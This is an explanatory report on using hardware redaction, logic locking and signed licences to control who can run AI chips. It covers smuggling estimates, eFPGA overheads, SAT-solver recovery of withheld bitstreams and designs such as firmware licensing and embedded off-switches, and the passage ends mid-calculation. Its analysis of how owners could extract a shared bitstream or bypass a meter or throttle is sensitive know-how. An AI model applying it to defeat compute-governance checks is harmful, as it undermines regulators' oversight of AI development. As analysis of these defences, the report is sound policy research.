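# Licensing AI chips with withheld configurations: redaction, key locking and key custody

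## Why anyone would lock an AI chip, and the ideas needed to follow the question

Hardware redaction protects a computer chip's design from the factory that makes it. Before sending the plans to the factory, the designer removes part of the circuit and puts a block of reprogrammable logic in its place. The finished chip does not work properly until someone loads the missing part, which the designer has kept secret. Engineers invented the technique to stop factories from copying designs or making extra chips to sell.

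AI policy has a similar problem. AI chips are the specialised processors that train and run AI models, and several researchers have proposed that the most powerful ones should work only with permission. A licensing authority (a regulator, a chipmaker or a group of states) would decide which chips may run and license them. If redaction can make a chip useless without a secret, the authority could in principle hold that secret. Whether this would work in practice depends largely on custody, meaning who has the secret, how it gets to the chip, and whether the chip's owner can read it out.

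### Why chips, and why export rules are not enough

Developing an AI system takes data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and send around the world, but chips are not. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold, and that very few companies can make a good one. TSMC dominates fabrication, Nvidia dominates design, and only a handful of firms, above all ASML, supply the machines that chip factories need. Fewer than three in every million chips produced in 2023 were high-end data-centre AI chips, so a rule aimed at them would leave nearly all other electronics unaffected.

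Computing power is also easy to measure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that large training runs are hard to hide because they need buildings and a great deal of electricity, and that the number of operations in a run roughly indicates how capable the resulting model will be.

These advantages may not last. Ansari warns that China is spending heavily to build its own chip industry, that developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability, and that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines scattered across continents. Scattered training defeats inspectors looking for one big cluster, but a licence acts on each chip separately, and O'Gara and colleagues expect licensing to suffer less. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises a political objection, arguing that states and large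 firms will tend to keep for themselves any resource that is easy to meter and to deny to others. If chips are a good point of control for public safety, they are an equally good one for other purposes.

Governments already restrict access to AI chips through export controls. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. These controls apply mainly at the point of sale, but a chip keeps working for years afterwards. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reported in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) that neither exporters nor officials had a reliable way of knowing who held a chip once it had left the country. Enforcement relied on checking buyers against a blacklist, but a buyer can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators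 may need years to expose it. In one reported case, a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. The model allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Customs records also suggest substantial smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

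Smuggling is only part of the difficulty, because a chip's buyer may not be its user. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or resold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. A check on the first buyer would not have shown who ended up using those chips.

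### Reporting, verifying and restricting

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware) that reports on or restricts the chip's use for a policy purpose. Such functions are common outside AI policy. An iPhone uses one to block unauthorised applications, and Google uses one to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

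Ansari sorts proposals for AI chips into monitoring, verification and enforcement. In monitoring, a chip might count its own operations and report the total. That total could be false, so verification adds evidence that an outsider can check. For example, a server at a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a challenge and timing the reply, which only that chip could have produced. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This can prove that a chip is outside a certain country, but it doesn't stop anyone from using a chip inside that country.

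Restriction limits what a chip can do. In the proposals that concern licensing, the chip slows down or stops unless it has a current chip licence, a digital message that lets it do a stated amount of work. (An export licence is different. It is a government's permission to ship goods.) Redaction is also a form of restriction, because a chip with a missing part doesn't work until someone supplies that part. The missing part doesn't make the chip report its location or workload.

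### Locking a circuit with one gate

Redaction grew out of logic locking, in which the designer adds gates to a circuit so that it computes correctly only with the right key.

A chip's wires carry ones and zeros, and its gates combine them. An XOR gate has two inputs and outputs 1 when they differ. Suppose the designer cuts a wire somewhere in the circuit and inserts an XOR gate, with the original signal on one input and a secret key bit on the other:

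| Signal on the wire | Key bit | Output of the XOR gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

An XOR gate passes the signal unchanged when its key bit is 0, so the circuit works as before. When the bit is 1, the gate flips the signal, and whatever lies downstream receives the wrong input. An XNOR gate does the opposite, flipping the signal when the bit is 0. *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security* (2022) credits the first locking scheme to Roy and colleagues in 2008. That scheme placed gates of both types at random throughout a design.

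*A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis* (2026) gives the general definition of a locked circuit. Let C<sub>o</sub>(X) be the output of the original circuit for an input X. The locked circuit C(X, K) also takes a key K, and there is a correct key K<sub>c</sub> such that C(X, K<sub>c</sub>) = C<sub>o</sub>(X) for every X. Older papers call this logic encryption, which is misleading because the key only determines which function the circuit computes, and the circuit doesn't encrypt anything.

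With 64 such gates there are 2<sup>64</sup> possible keys, far too many to try one after another on a chip. But that number overstates the scheme's security, because an attacker may not have to try each key. *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu, 2019) describes how researchers in 2015 undermined every locking method then known by comparing the locked design with a working chip and ruling out wrong keys in batches. Later schemes resisted that attack, but several of them were broken by other attacks.

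After the factory returns the locked chips, the design house or a facility it trusts writes the key into a memory on each chip that is meant to resist tampering. Knechtel and colleagues mention in passing that engineers were still working out how to build such a memory securely. This is a minor problem for a design house worried about its factory, but a serious one for a licensing authority, because its chips will spend years in the hands of the people it wants to restrain.

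### From look-up tables to the bitstream

An XOR gate leaves the original circuit visible. Someone studying the design knows that the gate either passes the signal or flips it, and only has to find out which. A designer can hide more by replacing a gate with a look-up table, which is a small memory.

A two-input look-up table stores one output bit for each of the four possible input combinations, 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the stored bits are 0001, the table behaves as an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If they are 0110, it behaves as an XOR gate. Four stored bits allow sixteen different functions, and the silicon looks the same for all of them. A table with n inputs stores 2<sup>n</sup> bits, so a six-input table stores 64 bits and can carry out any of 2<sup>64</sup> functions.

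A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip made largely of look-up tables and programmable switches that connect the wires between them. The customer decides after purchase what circuit it will be. An embedded FPGA, or eFPGA, is a block of the same programmable circuitry inside an otherwise fixed chip. The block has no particular function without its bitstream, the configuration data that specifies the contents of every table and the setting of every switch.

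In redaction, the designer moves part of the circuit into an eFPGA and withholds the bitstream, which serves as the key. Unlike the key in the XOR example, which corrects an otherwise complete circuit, this key is the missing part of the circuit.

### Shared secrets and signatures

Published proposals for chip licences mostly rely on a different kind of key, and much of the argument about custody depends on that difference.

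A shared secret is a value that both sides must hold and keep hidden, such as a password. A redacted chip's bitstream is also a shared secret, because the authority keeps a copy and the chip must contain it in usable form whenever the hidden part is running. Anyone who copies the bitstream from either the authority or the chip has everything the authority could supply.

A digital signature uses a matched pair of keys. The licensing authority makes the pair, publishes one key and keeps the other private. It signs each licence with the private key, also called the issuing key, and the chip uses the public key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the licence. If the keys are long enough, nobody has a practical way to work out the private key from the public one, so an owner who takes the chip apart and reads the public key learns nothing that helps them forge a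 licence. But an owner who could overwrite the public key with one of their own could sign their own licences, so O'Gara and colleagues have chips store the authority's public key in memory that nobody can modify.

Signatures look clearly better on this comparison, but checking one only produces a yes or a no, and another circuit has to act on the answer by letting the chip run or holding it back. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner might tamper with the meter that counts the work, or bypass the part that throttles the chip. The best reason for a licensing authority to take an interest in redaction is that it doesn't rely on a yes or no that can be bypassed. If the eFPGA is empty, part of the processor is missing, and forcing a "yes" somewhere else won't restore it.

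The drawback is that every working chip contains a valuable secret, quite possibly the same one. All chips of one design are missing the same part, so one bitstream completes them all unless something else varies from chip to chip. An attacker who reads a shared bitstream out of one chip doesn't need to open the rest. This undermines a common argument about physical attacks, made by Ansari, that even a state with a specialised laboratory could not open and edit thousands of chips one at a time.

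Signatures do not remove every secret from the chip. The location check above works only if each chip has a device key, a secret unique to it that the owner cannot copy into a second chip somewhere else. Stealing one device key lets the thief impersonate one chip, which is much less harmful than losing a secret common to all of them. A signature scheme is also no more secure than its issuing key. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), one of the more detailed licensing designs, says that its own framework depends on the secure management of authorisation keys as well as on the circuits.

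### Three levels of adversary

The protection these keys need depends on who wants them. Ordinary chip security mostly protects the owner from outsiders. Here the possible attacker is the owner, who has physical access to the chip and as much time as they like. An "adversary" can be a company evading a regulation as well as an enemy state.

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 CNAS report by Aarne and colleagues, distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and very much want to avoid detection. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will put substantial resources into breaking a mechanism but still want to avoid detection. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend heavily and don't care whether they are detected.

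The levels describe how much an attacker will spend and how much they fear discovery, not who they are. They are easy to confuse with Ansari's scale, which runs from commercial firms through non-state groups to nation states. For example, a state that has signed a treaty and wants to appear compliant is a covert adversary, but it becomes an open one if it leaves the treaty, even though it still has the same laboratories.

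Fear of discovery lowers the standard that the hardware has to meet. The essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* borrows an argument from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell that cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. If cheating would bring in $100 million and getting caught would cost $1 billion, any chance of detection above 10% is enough. So against covert adversaries, CNAS suggests, it may be enough for chips to be tamper-evident, meaning that an attack leaves marks which an occasional inspection would find. Against open adversaries, chips need to withstand the attack.

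Redaction is hard to combine with tamper-evidence, which works when the chip that someone attacked is also the chip that is misused. If every chip of a design uses the same bitstream, an attacker can open one chip, extract the bitstream and throw the chip away. The other chips can then run on the copied bitstream with no signs of tampering, so an inspector would have to notice that a chip was missing.

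### The question

Could a licensing authority use a withheld bitstream to control who runs AI chips, and where would its custody of the secret fail? This report first covers how much of a chip redaction can hide, how much overhead it adds, and whether published licensing designs already provide this control without redaction. It then follows the secret from delivery to the right chip, to storage inside hardware that the owner controls, to the keys that the authority has to guard on its own premises. Next it covers how to end a permission or recover after a secret has leaked. It ends with what governments and chipmakers have adopted so far, because that determines how much of this anyone could put into practice soon.

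## How redaction withholds part of a chip, what it costs and how well it hides

Redaction adds only a few steps to the way companies already design chips. Engineers describe a chip in code before anyone draws it, and they divide the code into modules. One module might add numbers, while another signals to the processor that the memory is ready. To redact a module, the designer replaces it with an eFPGA, which contains a grid of tables and switches called a fabric.

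### From a module to a bitstream

*Exploring eFPGA-based Redaction for IP Protection* (Bhandari, Thalakkattu Moosa and colleagues, 2021) uses a flow in which the designer first picks a module and gives it to OpenFPGA, a free program that generates custom fabrics. OpenFPGA chooses the smallest grid that fits the module. The designer then simulates the fabric with the module loaded to confirm that it behaves like the original.

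The fabric replaces the module in the chip's layout, the design tools arrange the rest of the chip around it, and the layout goes to the factory. Meanwhile, the designer compiles the module into a bitstream. One program translates the code into look-up tables, another gives each table a place in the grid and finds a path for every wire, and the result becomes a list of bits that the factory never receives. Once the finished chips come back, someone the designer trusts loads the bits into them, which makes them work.

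In these fabrics, the bits enter one per clock cycle and are stored in memory cells called flip-flops. Flip-flops lose their contents when the power goes off, so the chip needs its bitstream again at every start. *CIPHR* (Dasgupta, Paria and Bhunia, 2026) compares this to how an ordinary FPGA starts up. For a licensing authority, the need to reload means that the secret bitstream must remain available to the chip for as long as it is in service, either in nearby memory or over a connection.

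DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run a programme called Obfuscated Manufacturing for GPS, which, as its name suggests, aims to let a factory make navigation chips without learning how they work. DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory also paid for part of Bhandari and colleagues' work. Redaction suits a military because the people who receive the bitstream are on its own side, whereas the buyers of licensed AI chips would not be on the licensor's side.

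### Which module to hide

A company worried about theft hides whatever makes its product better than its rivals'. *ARIANNA* (Collini, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) automates part of the choice of what to hide. Its software scores each module by how many of the chip's important outputs it affects, then rules out any module with too many connections for the fabric.

A licensing authority would care more about making a chip useless without its bitstream than about keeping the design secret. Bhandari and colleagues (2021) suggest that a designer who wants to spoil the output for unauthorised users could look for the module that most influences the outputs, even if that module's design is ordinary.

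But a simple module is easy to guess. The modules in that study included an adder and a circuit that checks whether a number is zero, and any chip engineer could write both from memory. Someone who knows what the missing module does doesn't need the authority's bitstream, because any bitstream that performs the same function will work. *SheLL* (Kamali, Azar and colleagues, 2023) addresses a version of this problem. Its method mostly hides the wiring between parts of a chip, which an attacker could replace with a standard connector, so it also hides some logic from the neighbouring parts.

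A company with an unusual circuit can count on copyists not knowing how it works, but some buyers of AI chips design such chips themselves and know roughly what most of the parts have to do. The authority would therefore have to hide something both essential and peculiar to that one chip, such as an arbitrary internal code that the other parts depend on.

### How many bits there are to hide

A look-up table with K inputs holds 2<sup>K</sup> bits, so four tables with four inputs hold 4 × 2<sup>4</sup> = 64 bits in total. Designers group tables into logic blocks, and a fabric with B blocks of N tables holds B × N × 2<sup>K</sup> bits of table contents. Adding one input to every table doubles the total.

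The switches need bits too, often more than the tables do. In the smallest fabric that Bhandari and colleagues tested in 2021, the logic block's eight four-input tables hold 128 of the bitstream's 563 bits. Routing signals around the fabric takes 336 bits, configuring the logic block takes 215 (including the 128 in the tables), and setting the fabric's connections to the rest of the chip takes 12. This fabric is just large enough to hold an adder for two-bit numbers.

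Two years later, Bhandari, Thalakkattu Moosa and colleagues generated 105 fabrics in *Not All Fabrics Are Created Equal* by varying the number of inputs per table, the number of tables per block and the size of the grid. Their bitstreams ran from 642 to 25,305 bits. The recovery tests show that comparing these lengths with the 128 or 256 bits of an ordinary encryption key overstates the fabrics' security.

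### Kinds of fabric

The coarse-grained approach replaces a whole module with one eFPGA block and fits well with standard design tools. Achronix, Flex Logix and QuickLogic already sell these blocks to chipmakers who want to change a circuit after manufacture. But commercial blocks start at about a thousand look-up tables, far more than the test circuits need, and Bhandari and colleagues recommend custom fabrics instead.

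Fine-grained redaction replaces selected gates with small lookup tables scattered through the circuit. *HIPR* (Dasgupta, Paria and Bhunia, 2025) uses it to hide gates and memory elements, and also scrambles the connections between them. A method called TRAP makes individual transistors programmable, but the software for designing such chips is less mature. SOAR, an eFPGA design, adds monitoring and a key that changes.

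Most eFPGAs are regular square grids, and a module rarely fills its grid. *NuRedact* (Das, Azar and Kamali, 2026) argues that the grids are regular because eFPGAs are usually made for customers who want to reprogram a chip for some future purpose, and who therefore need spare capacity everywhere. A redacted chip only has to run one hidden module. Their software fits the module into an ordinary grid, records which tiles it uses, and then builds an irregular fabric from only those tiles, packed closely.

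### What redaction costs

In 2021, Mohan, Atli and colleagues redacted part of a processor based on the open RISC-V standard and the circuit that generates a GPS ranging code (*Hardware Redaction via Designer-Directed Fine-Grained eFPGA Insertion*). The table shows their results with those of two other studies that also compare the redacted circuit with the original. PicoSoC is a small RISC-V processor system. "Process" means the generation of manufacturing technology, and lower numbers are newer and denser.

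| Source | Circuit and fabric | Process | Area, original = 1 | Delay, original = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohan and colleagues | RISC-V control path | 22 nm | 1.89 | 2.36 |
| Mohan and colleagues | GPS code generator | 22 nm | 1.39 | about 1 |
| Bhandari and colleagues, 2021 | PicoSoC with a 3×3 fabric | 45 nm | 1.07 | 1.46 |
| Bhandari and colleagues, 2021 | PicoSoC with a 6×6 fabric | 45 nm | 2.40 | 3.67 |
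| Kamali and colleagues | PicoSoC, mostly wiring hidden | 130 nm | 1.39 | 1.47 |
| Kamali and colleagues | Small deep-learning accelerator, mostly wiring hidden | 130 nm | 1.29 | 1.40 |

Delay matters because a chip's slowest path limits its clock speed. With the 6×6 fabric, PicoSoC's slowest path went from 1.28 nanoseconds to 4.71, so the processor could run at just over a quarter of its original speed. It also used 2.3 times as much power. Bhandari and colleagues warn that a module with plenty of time to spare in the original chip can become the bottleneck once it moves into a fabric.

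The figures are much worse for single modules than for whole chips. PicoSoC's memory signal took up 259 square micrometres as fixed logic and 21,182 as a fabric, about 82 times as much. A 12-bit adder grew by a factor of more than 560 because its many inputs and outputs required a 7×7 fabric, and it used only 19% of the logic in that fabric. The totals in the table are tolerable because the designers hid very little of each chip.

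Later work has reduced the overheads. Collini and colleagues report overheads up to 3.3 times lower than with a single standard fabric, on a 45 nm process. The best case was SHA-256, a common cryptographic circuit, where their software shrank the fabric from 11×11 to 4×4. In their own security tests, however, the solver recovered the bitstream of every 4×4 fabric within 48 hours. They acknowledge that a designer who chose such a fabric would have to add other protection.

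Das and colleagues report cutting area by up to a factor of nine compared with a uniform fabric, on a 130 nm process. The ninefold saving came from a RISC-V arbiter that used only 5 of the 36 tiles in its original grid, leaving much to cut. With the default settings, the same module shrank by a factor of 5.7. The other modules saved between 10% and 54%. All these savings are relative to another fabric, so they do not show how much larger the redacted circuit is than the original.

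Fine-grained redaction looks better when the designer wants to hide a lot. Dasgupta and colleagues claim that *HIPR* adds 10 to 100 times less area than earlier techniques. In *CIPHR*, the same three researchers redacted entire modules of 6,000 to 10,000 cells in a 15 nm cell library. The area overhead averaged 3.4 times the original with the *HIPR* method and between 5.9 and 9.2 times with their newer method, which adds random changes to disguise the structure. Power is the larger problem, with the newer method's overhead averaging between 15 and 23 times the original.

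To compare this with *SheLL*, Dasgupta and colleagues scaled up *SheLL*'s average area, which was 1.48 times the original. *SheLL* had hidden about 273 gates and *CIPHR* about 18,000, so they multiplied 1.48 by roughly 66 and got an overhead of 97 times. This probably overstates the gap, because the 1.48 appears to include the original circuit as well as what *SheLL* added. Scaling only the added 0.48 gives about 32. Even so, a figure like 1.48 is low mainly because the hidden part is small.

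### How far this is from an AI accelerator

All of these circuits are far smaller than a modern AI chip. PicoSoC covers about 0.11 square millimetres. Nvidia's H100 covers 814, about 7,500 times as much, and its process packs far more transistors into each square millimetre. The most similar circuit in the literature is the small accelerator that Kamali and colleagues tested, which has four modules. They hid the connections between its memory interface and its processing elements. Those connections would be sensible to consider hiding in a real AI chip too, since an accelerator can't do anything without data from memory.

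A fabric that doubles the area of a tiny processor would take up a negligible share of an H100, and so would one a hundred times bigger. Area is therefore hardly an obstacle for a licensing authority if hiding one small module is enough to stop the chip. But hiding even 1% of the chip in eFPGAs, at the 82-fold growth of PicoSoC's memory signal, would require fabrics with about 82% of the original chip's area.

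The loss of speed is a more serious problem. Buyers pay for AI chips by what they can compute, and a slow fabric in the path of every calculation would slow all of them down. The authority would do better to redact something that works only occasionally, such as the logic that sets up a job, than the multipliers. But a module that does less of the chip's main work may be easier to do without or build around. No published experiment has tested this trade-off on a chip of realistic size.

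### How researchers test the hiding

Most tests of redaction give the attacker the netlist, which is the full list of a chip's gates and connections, and a working chip with the bitstream loaded. The attacker can feed inputs to the working chip and observe its outputs. In both of Bhandari and colleagues' studies, the attacker can also distinguish the fabric from the rest of the chip, and can set and read the chip's internal memory cells through the circuitry that factories use for testing. The only restriction is that the attacker may not read the bitstream directly.

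This is severe by the standards of design theft but realistic for licensing, because an owner who wants to run a thousand chips without permission can get permission for one and study it. The netlist is harder to get, but a factory has most of it, and specialists can reconstruct one from a finished chip.

Attackers usually try to recover the bitstream with a SAT solver, a program that searches for true and false values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions. The unknown values are the bitstream's bits, and the conditions come from the working chip's behaviour. This method undermined the early locking schemes in 2015. Fabrics resist it better than single locking gates do, partly because their switches could connect wires in loops, which solvers handle badly.

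Collini and colleagues argue that designers can avoid all of these attacks by permanently closing off the test circuitry once the factory has finished with it. That may be good advice, but the protection then depends on closed test access rather than on the fabric. The chip is safe only as long as the owner, who has it on a bench, can't reopen that access.

### Why a longer bitstream is not always a safer one

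In 2021 Bhandari and colleagues recovered the bitstream of a 3×3 fabric in about nine minutes. Their solver could not solve 4×4 or 5×5 fabrics within 48 hours, so they advised designers to use at least a 4×4. In 2023 they tested many more fabrics. The standard method recovered nine of the 35 4×4 designs. A refined version recovered 34, and a further adjustment recovered the last one. They also recovered around half of the 5×5 designs, up from only one with the standard method.

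The same results show that the number of bits is a poor guide to how hard a fabric is to attack. A 4×4 fabric with about 4,000 bits lasted five minutes, and one with more than 5,500 lasted less than eight hours, but a 5×5 fabric with only about 3,000 bits resisted the attack. The total number of gates the solver had to handle and the complexity of the wiring between logic blocks predicted the difficulty better. Adding dummy inputs to a table makes its share of the bitstream grow exponentially, but Dasgupta and colleagues note that security against an attacker with a working chip does not grow with it.

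It is unclear how much the difficulty of recovering a bitstream depends on the circuit inside the fabric. Bhandari and colleagues put three different circuits into the same 3×3 fabric in 2021, and the solver took almost exactly as long on each. But in Das and colleagues' tests, two modules both had 937-bit bitstreams, and the solver recovered one in about 11 hours and never finished the other.

Das and colleagues attacked ten modules in their irregular fabrics. The attacks succeeded on two small modules, in about two and eleven hours, and ran out of time or memory on the other eight. They conclude that fabrics with at least five logic tiles offer practical resistance. But they ran the attacks on a desktop computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, so the failures are weak evidence about what a company or a state could do. In 2021 Bhandari and colleagues' solver kept crashing on a 4×4 fabric until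 they gave it 128 gigabytes, and a 5×5 fabric needed 512.

### What a time-out proves

Almost all the evidence that redaction resists attack comes from tests in which a particular solver, on a particular machine, did not finish within a set time, usually two days. That limit is convenient for a researcher with a hundred fabrics to test, but someone with a warehouse full of unlicensed AI chips could wait a year, more than 180 times as long, and rent better computers. If all the chips share a bitstream, as in the simplest form of redaction, one successful attack would unlock them all.

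Solvers also improve, and a fabric can't be enlarged after manufacture. In 2021 researchers advised using a 4×4 fabric, but their next paper overturned that advice. Collini and colleagues tell designers to test every candidate fabric against current attacks and to update the list of safe ones when new attacks appear. They found no 6×6 fabric that was broken within 48 hours. That helps someone designing a chip now, but an authority would need the list to stay correct for as long as the chips remain useful.

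### Recovering part of the function

An attacker may not need the exact bitstream. Collini and colleagues cite two methods that recover an approximation. FuncTeller tests how the fabric responds to inputs and reconstructs a roughly correct function, and its success does not depend on the fabric's configuration. MANTIS uses machine learning and produces bitstreams with error rates of 10% to 20%. Choosing a bigger or more tangled fabric, the main defence against exact recovery, therefore does not protect against every attack.

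An approximate copy may reveal most of what is valuable about a design to a thief, but its usefulness to someone who wants to run an AI chip depends on which module it replaces. A memory controller that is wrong one time in ten would almost certainly crash the machine. Small errors in arithmetic might do less harm, since neural networks tolerate some imprecision. An engineer could also use an approximation to work out what kind of circuit is missing, then write an exact one. This is another reason for a licensing authority to avoid hiding standard parts.

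Researchers disagree about whether an attacker can learn anything about the hidden logic from the netlist alone. Das and colleagues treat eFPGAs as inherently resistant to attacks based on a circuit's structure, and test only against solvers. Dasgupta and colleagues say that existing redaction leaves the connections between hidden blocks unchanged, so an attacker can look for a match in a library of known designs. Their method makes random changes to try to prevent this. In their tests, designs from an earlier fine-grained method, EvoLUTe, scored 10 to 20 times higher for similarity than their own. However, they imitated EvoLUTe with another tool because they had no access to its software.

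### What a proof would have to show

Cryptographers prefer to judge security by formal definitions rather than by whether an attack times out. *Towards a Formal Treatment of Logic Locking* (Beerel et al., 2022, *Transactions on Cryptographic Hardware and Embedded Systems*) provides some definitions for logic locking. One of them, as Kamali and colleagues explain, is indistinguishability, which means that the structure of a locked circuit gives an attacker no useful information about the original.

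Dasgupta and colleagues borrow the same idea from encryption and write it as a formula. Suppose the attacker knows that a protected design is one of two candidates and has to say which. The design is indistinguishable if the chance of a right answer is at most

P = 1/2 + ξ(λ)

where λ is a measure of security such as the length of the key, and ξ is a quantity that becomes negligible as λ grows. In other words, the attacker does hardly better than by tossing a coin. *CIPHR* does not prove that its designs meet this standard. It measures how much they resemble one another, which is useful evidence of a weaker kind.

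A universal circuit, which can be configured to compute any function up to a certain size, does meet it, according to Kamali and colleagues. If one designer uses it to hide an adder and another uses it to hide a comparator, the two layouts are identical, so the factory can learn nothing by looking at them. An eFPGA resembles a universal circuit, which is the best theoretical argument in its favour. But the resemblance weakens when designers save money by choosing the smallest fabric that fits, or by trimming it to the tiles that one module uses, because the fabric's size and shape then depend on what it hides.

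This kind of guarantee is also limited to what an attacker can learn from the layout, which matters more for licensing than for theft. Anyone with a working chip can tell an adder from a comparator by giving it two numbers. The theory supports redaction against a dishonest factory that has only the plans, but gives much less support against an owner who has a licensed chip running next to an unlicensed one.

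### What the tests leave out

All the results so far concern an attacker who tries to work out the bitstream. The redaction studies do not consider an attacker who reads it directly. Das and colleagues assume that the bitstream is never available unencrypted and that the connections used to load it lie inside the system's security perimeter. They exclude invasive physical extraction, in which someone opens the chip to get at its contents, and advanced side-channel attacks on the bitstream loader. A side channel is an unintended leak, such as a change in power consumption that depends on the bits passing through. They write that these attacks are "important but excluded here to align with prior redaction work".

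They are right about the earlier work. Both studies by Bhandari and colleagues exclude physical attacks such as optical probing from their scope. Dasgupta and colleagues mention that side channels and tiny probes can threaten a bitstream, but assume that designers can reuse the protections in ordinary FPGAs.

This division of labour is reasonable for the original purpose, because the distrusted factory never has the bitstream to probe. The owner of a licensed AI chip has the bitstream and controls the power supply, cooling, circuit board and building, so the security perimeter that Das and colleagues assume is on the attacker's own premises. The bitstream has to cross that perimeter every time the chip starts, and the bits stay in the fabric while the chip is working. An owner who can read them there doesn't need a solver, however large the fabric is.

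## Published designs for licensing AI chips, and how redaction compares

Most published licence designs avoid this problem by keeping the most valuable secret, the issuing key, off the chip. They differ in which part of the chip checks a licence, how hard that part is to bypass, and what a chip can still do without a licence.

### A licence, a meter and a throttle

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, described the basic scheme in 2024 and called it offline licensing. O'Gara and colleagues, whose report Kulp co-wrote, divide it into three parts. A licence sets how much work the chip may do, and a meter on the chip counts the work. When the count reaches the licensed amount, a throttle slows or stops the chip until the owner supplies a new licence. The chip doesn't need a connection to the authority while it works, because the owner can carry the licence to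 it as a small file.

What a meter counts affects which users it restricts. The options Kulp and colleagues list include arithmetic operations, data moved to and from memory, traffic between chips, energy and clock cycles. Counting traffic between chips would mainly restrict people who spread a large job over many chips, while clock cycles run at the same rate whatever the chip is doing. Modern AI chips already count many of these. Ansari considers the existing counters the cheapest way to build a meter and the weakest, because engineers designed them for debugging and anyone can reach them through the firmware. A chip that keeps several counts can at least check them against one another.

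Ansari reports that in Kulp and colleagues' version, a chip with an expired licence falls back to 1% of its performance, so a job that normally takes a day would take more than three months. A throttle could also restrict only one ability, such as moving data to memory. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticises existing proposals for being all or nothing. A full shutdown also stops whatever else is running on the same machine, so the paper argues for hardware that can slow AI work by degrees.

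### A licence that arrives as a firmware update

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal licensing scheme that a chipmaker could send to its customers as a firmware update. Each licence contains a number of clock cycles, the identity of one chip and a serial number, and the regulator signs the whole file.

When the chip starts, it looks for a licence in its memory. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is sensible and that the signature is genuine. If all four checks pass, the chip records the serial number, loads the allowance into its meter and begins work. The meter counts down with each clock cycle, and when it reaches zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

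The serial number stops an owner from reusing a licence on the same chip, and the chip's identity stops them from using it on many chips. Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which is just under six days of continuous use at two billion cycles a second. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they closely track running time, which is easy to write into a regulation. The scheme does not distinguish between kinds of work.

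The chip has to record used licences in memory the owner can't erase. One option is a set of microscopic fuses that the chip can blow but never restore. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of them to spare. If each licence used up one fuse, a chip with a hundred fuses and a working life of five years would need licences lasting at least 18 days. Petrie suggests that a chip without suitable memory send out a request containing random data, which the regulator signs and returns. An old licence won't match the random data in a new request, so the chip doesn't need to remember which licences it has used.

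The main advantage of this design is speed. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six, and that the design could be running on chips within a year, including chips already sold. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has the necessary security features, but they do not state how much protected memory is free. Owners would have little reason to install the update voluntarily. Petrie suggested that a government could compel them, or make the update a condition of buying more chips or keeping a warranty.

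The design depends on the chip refusing any firmware its maker has not signed. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that this protection does not fully withstand physical attack. An owner who gets past it can run firmware with no licence check.

### Thousands of small off-switches

Petrie's later design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, replaces the single check with thousands. The chipmaker scatters small circuits called security blocks across the chip and gives each one a simple job that the chip can't do without, such as sending packets of data left or right according to their address. A block does its job only while it has permission. The cycle runs as follows:

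1. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero, so none of them does its job.
2. Each block generates a nonce, here a random number of 128 bits. A controller on the chip gathers the nonces, and the owner sends them to the authority.
3. The authority signs a licence for each nonce and sends the licences back.
4. Each block checks its licence against a public key that is part of its wiring. If the signature is genuine and the nonce is the right one, the block increases its allowance.
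5. The block subtracts one from the allowance for every operation, and stops at zero.

An old licence is useless because it was issued for an old nonce, and nonces practically never repeat. Suppose a million chips have 10,000 blocks each, and every block receives two licences a day for five years. Even after those 36 trillion or so licences, the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>. But the authority would have to issue 20 billion licences a day, or roughly 230,000 a second. If each licence needs its own signature, the authority has to keep its most sensitive key in constant use.

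The blocks would take up very little of the chip. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 gates, and at four transistors a gate Petrie rounds the size of a block up to 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would add

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.005

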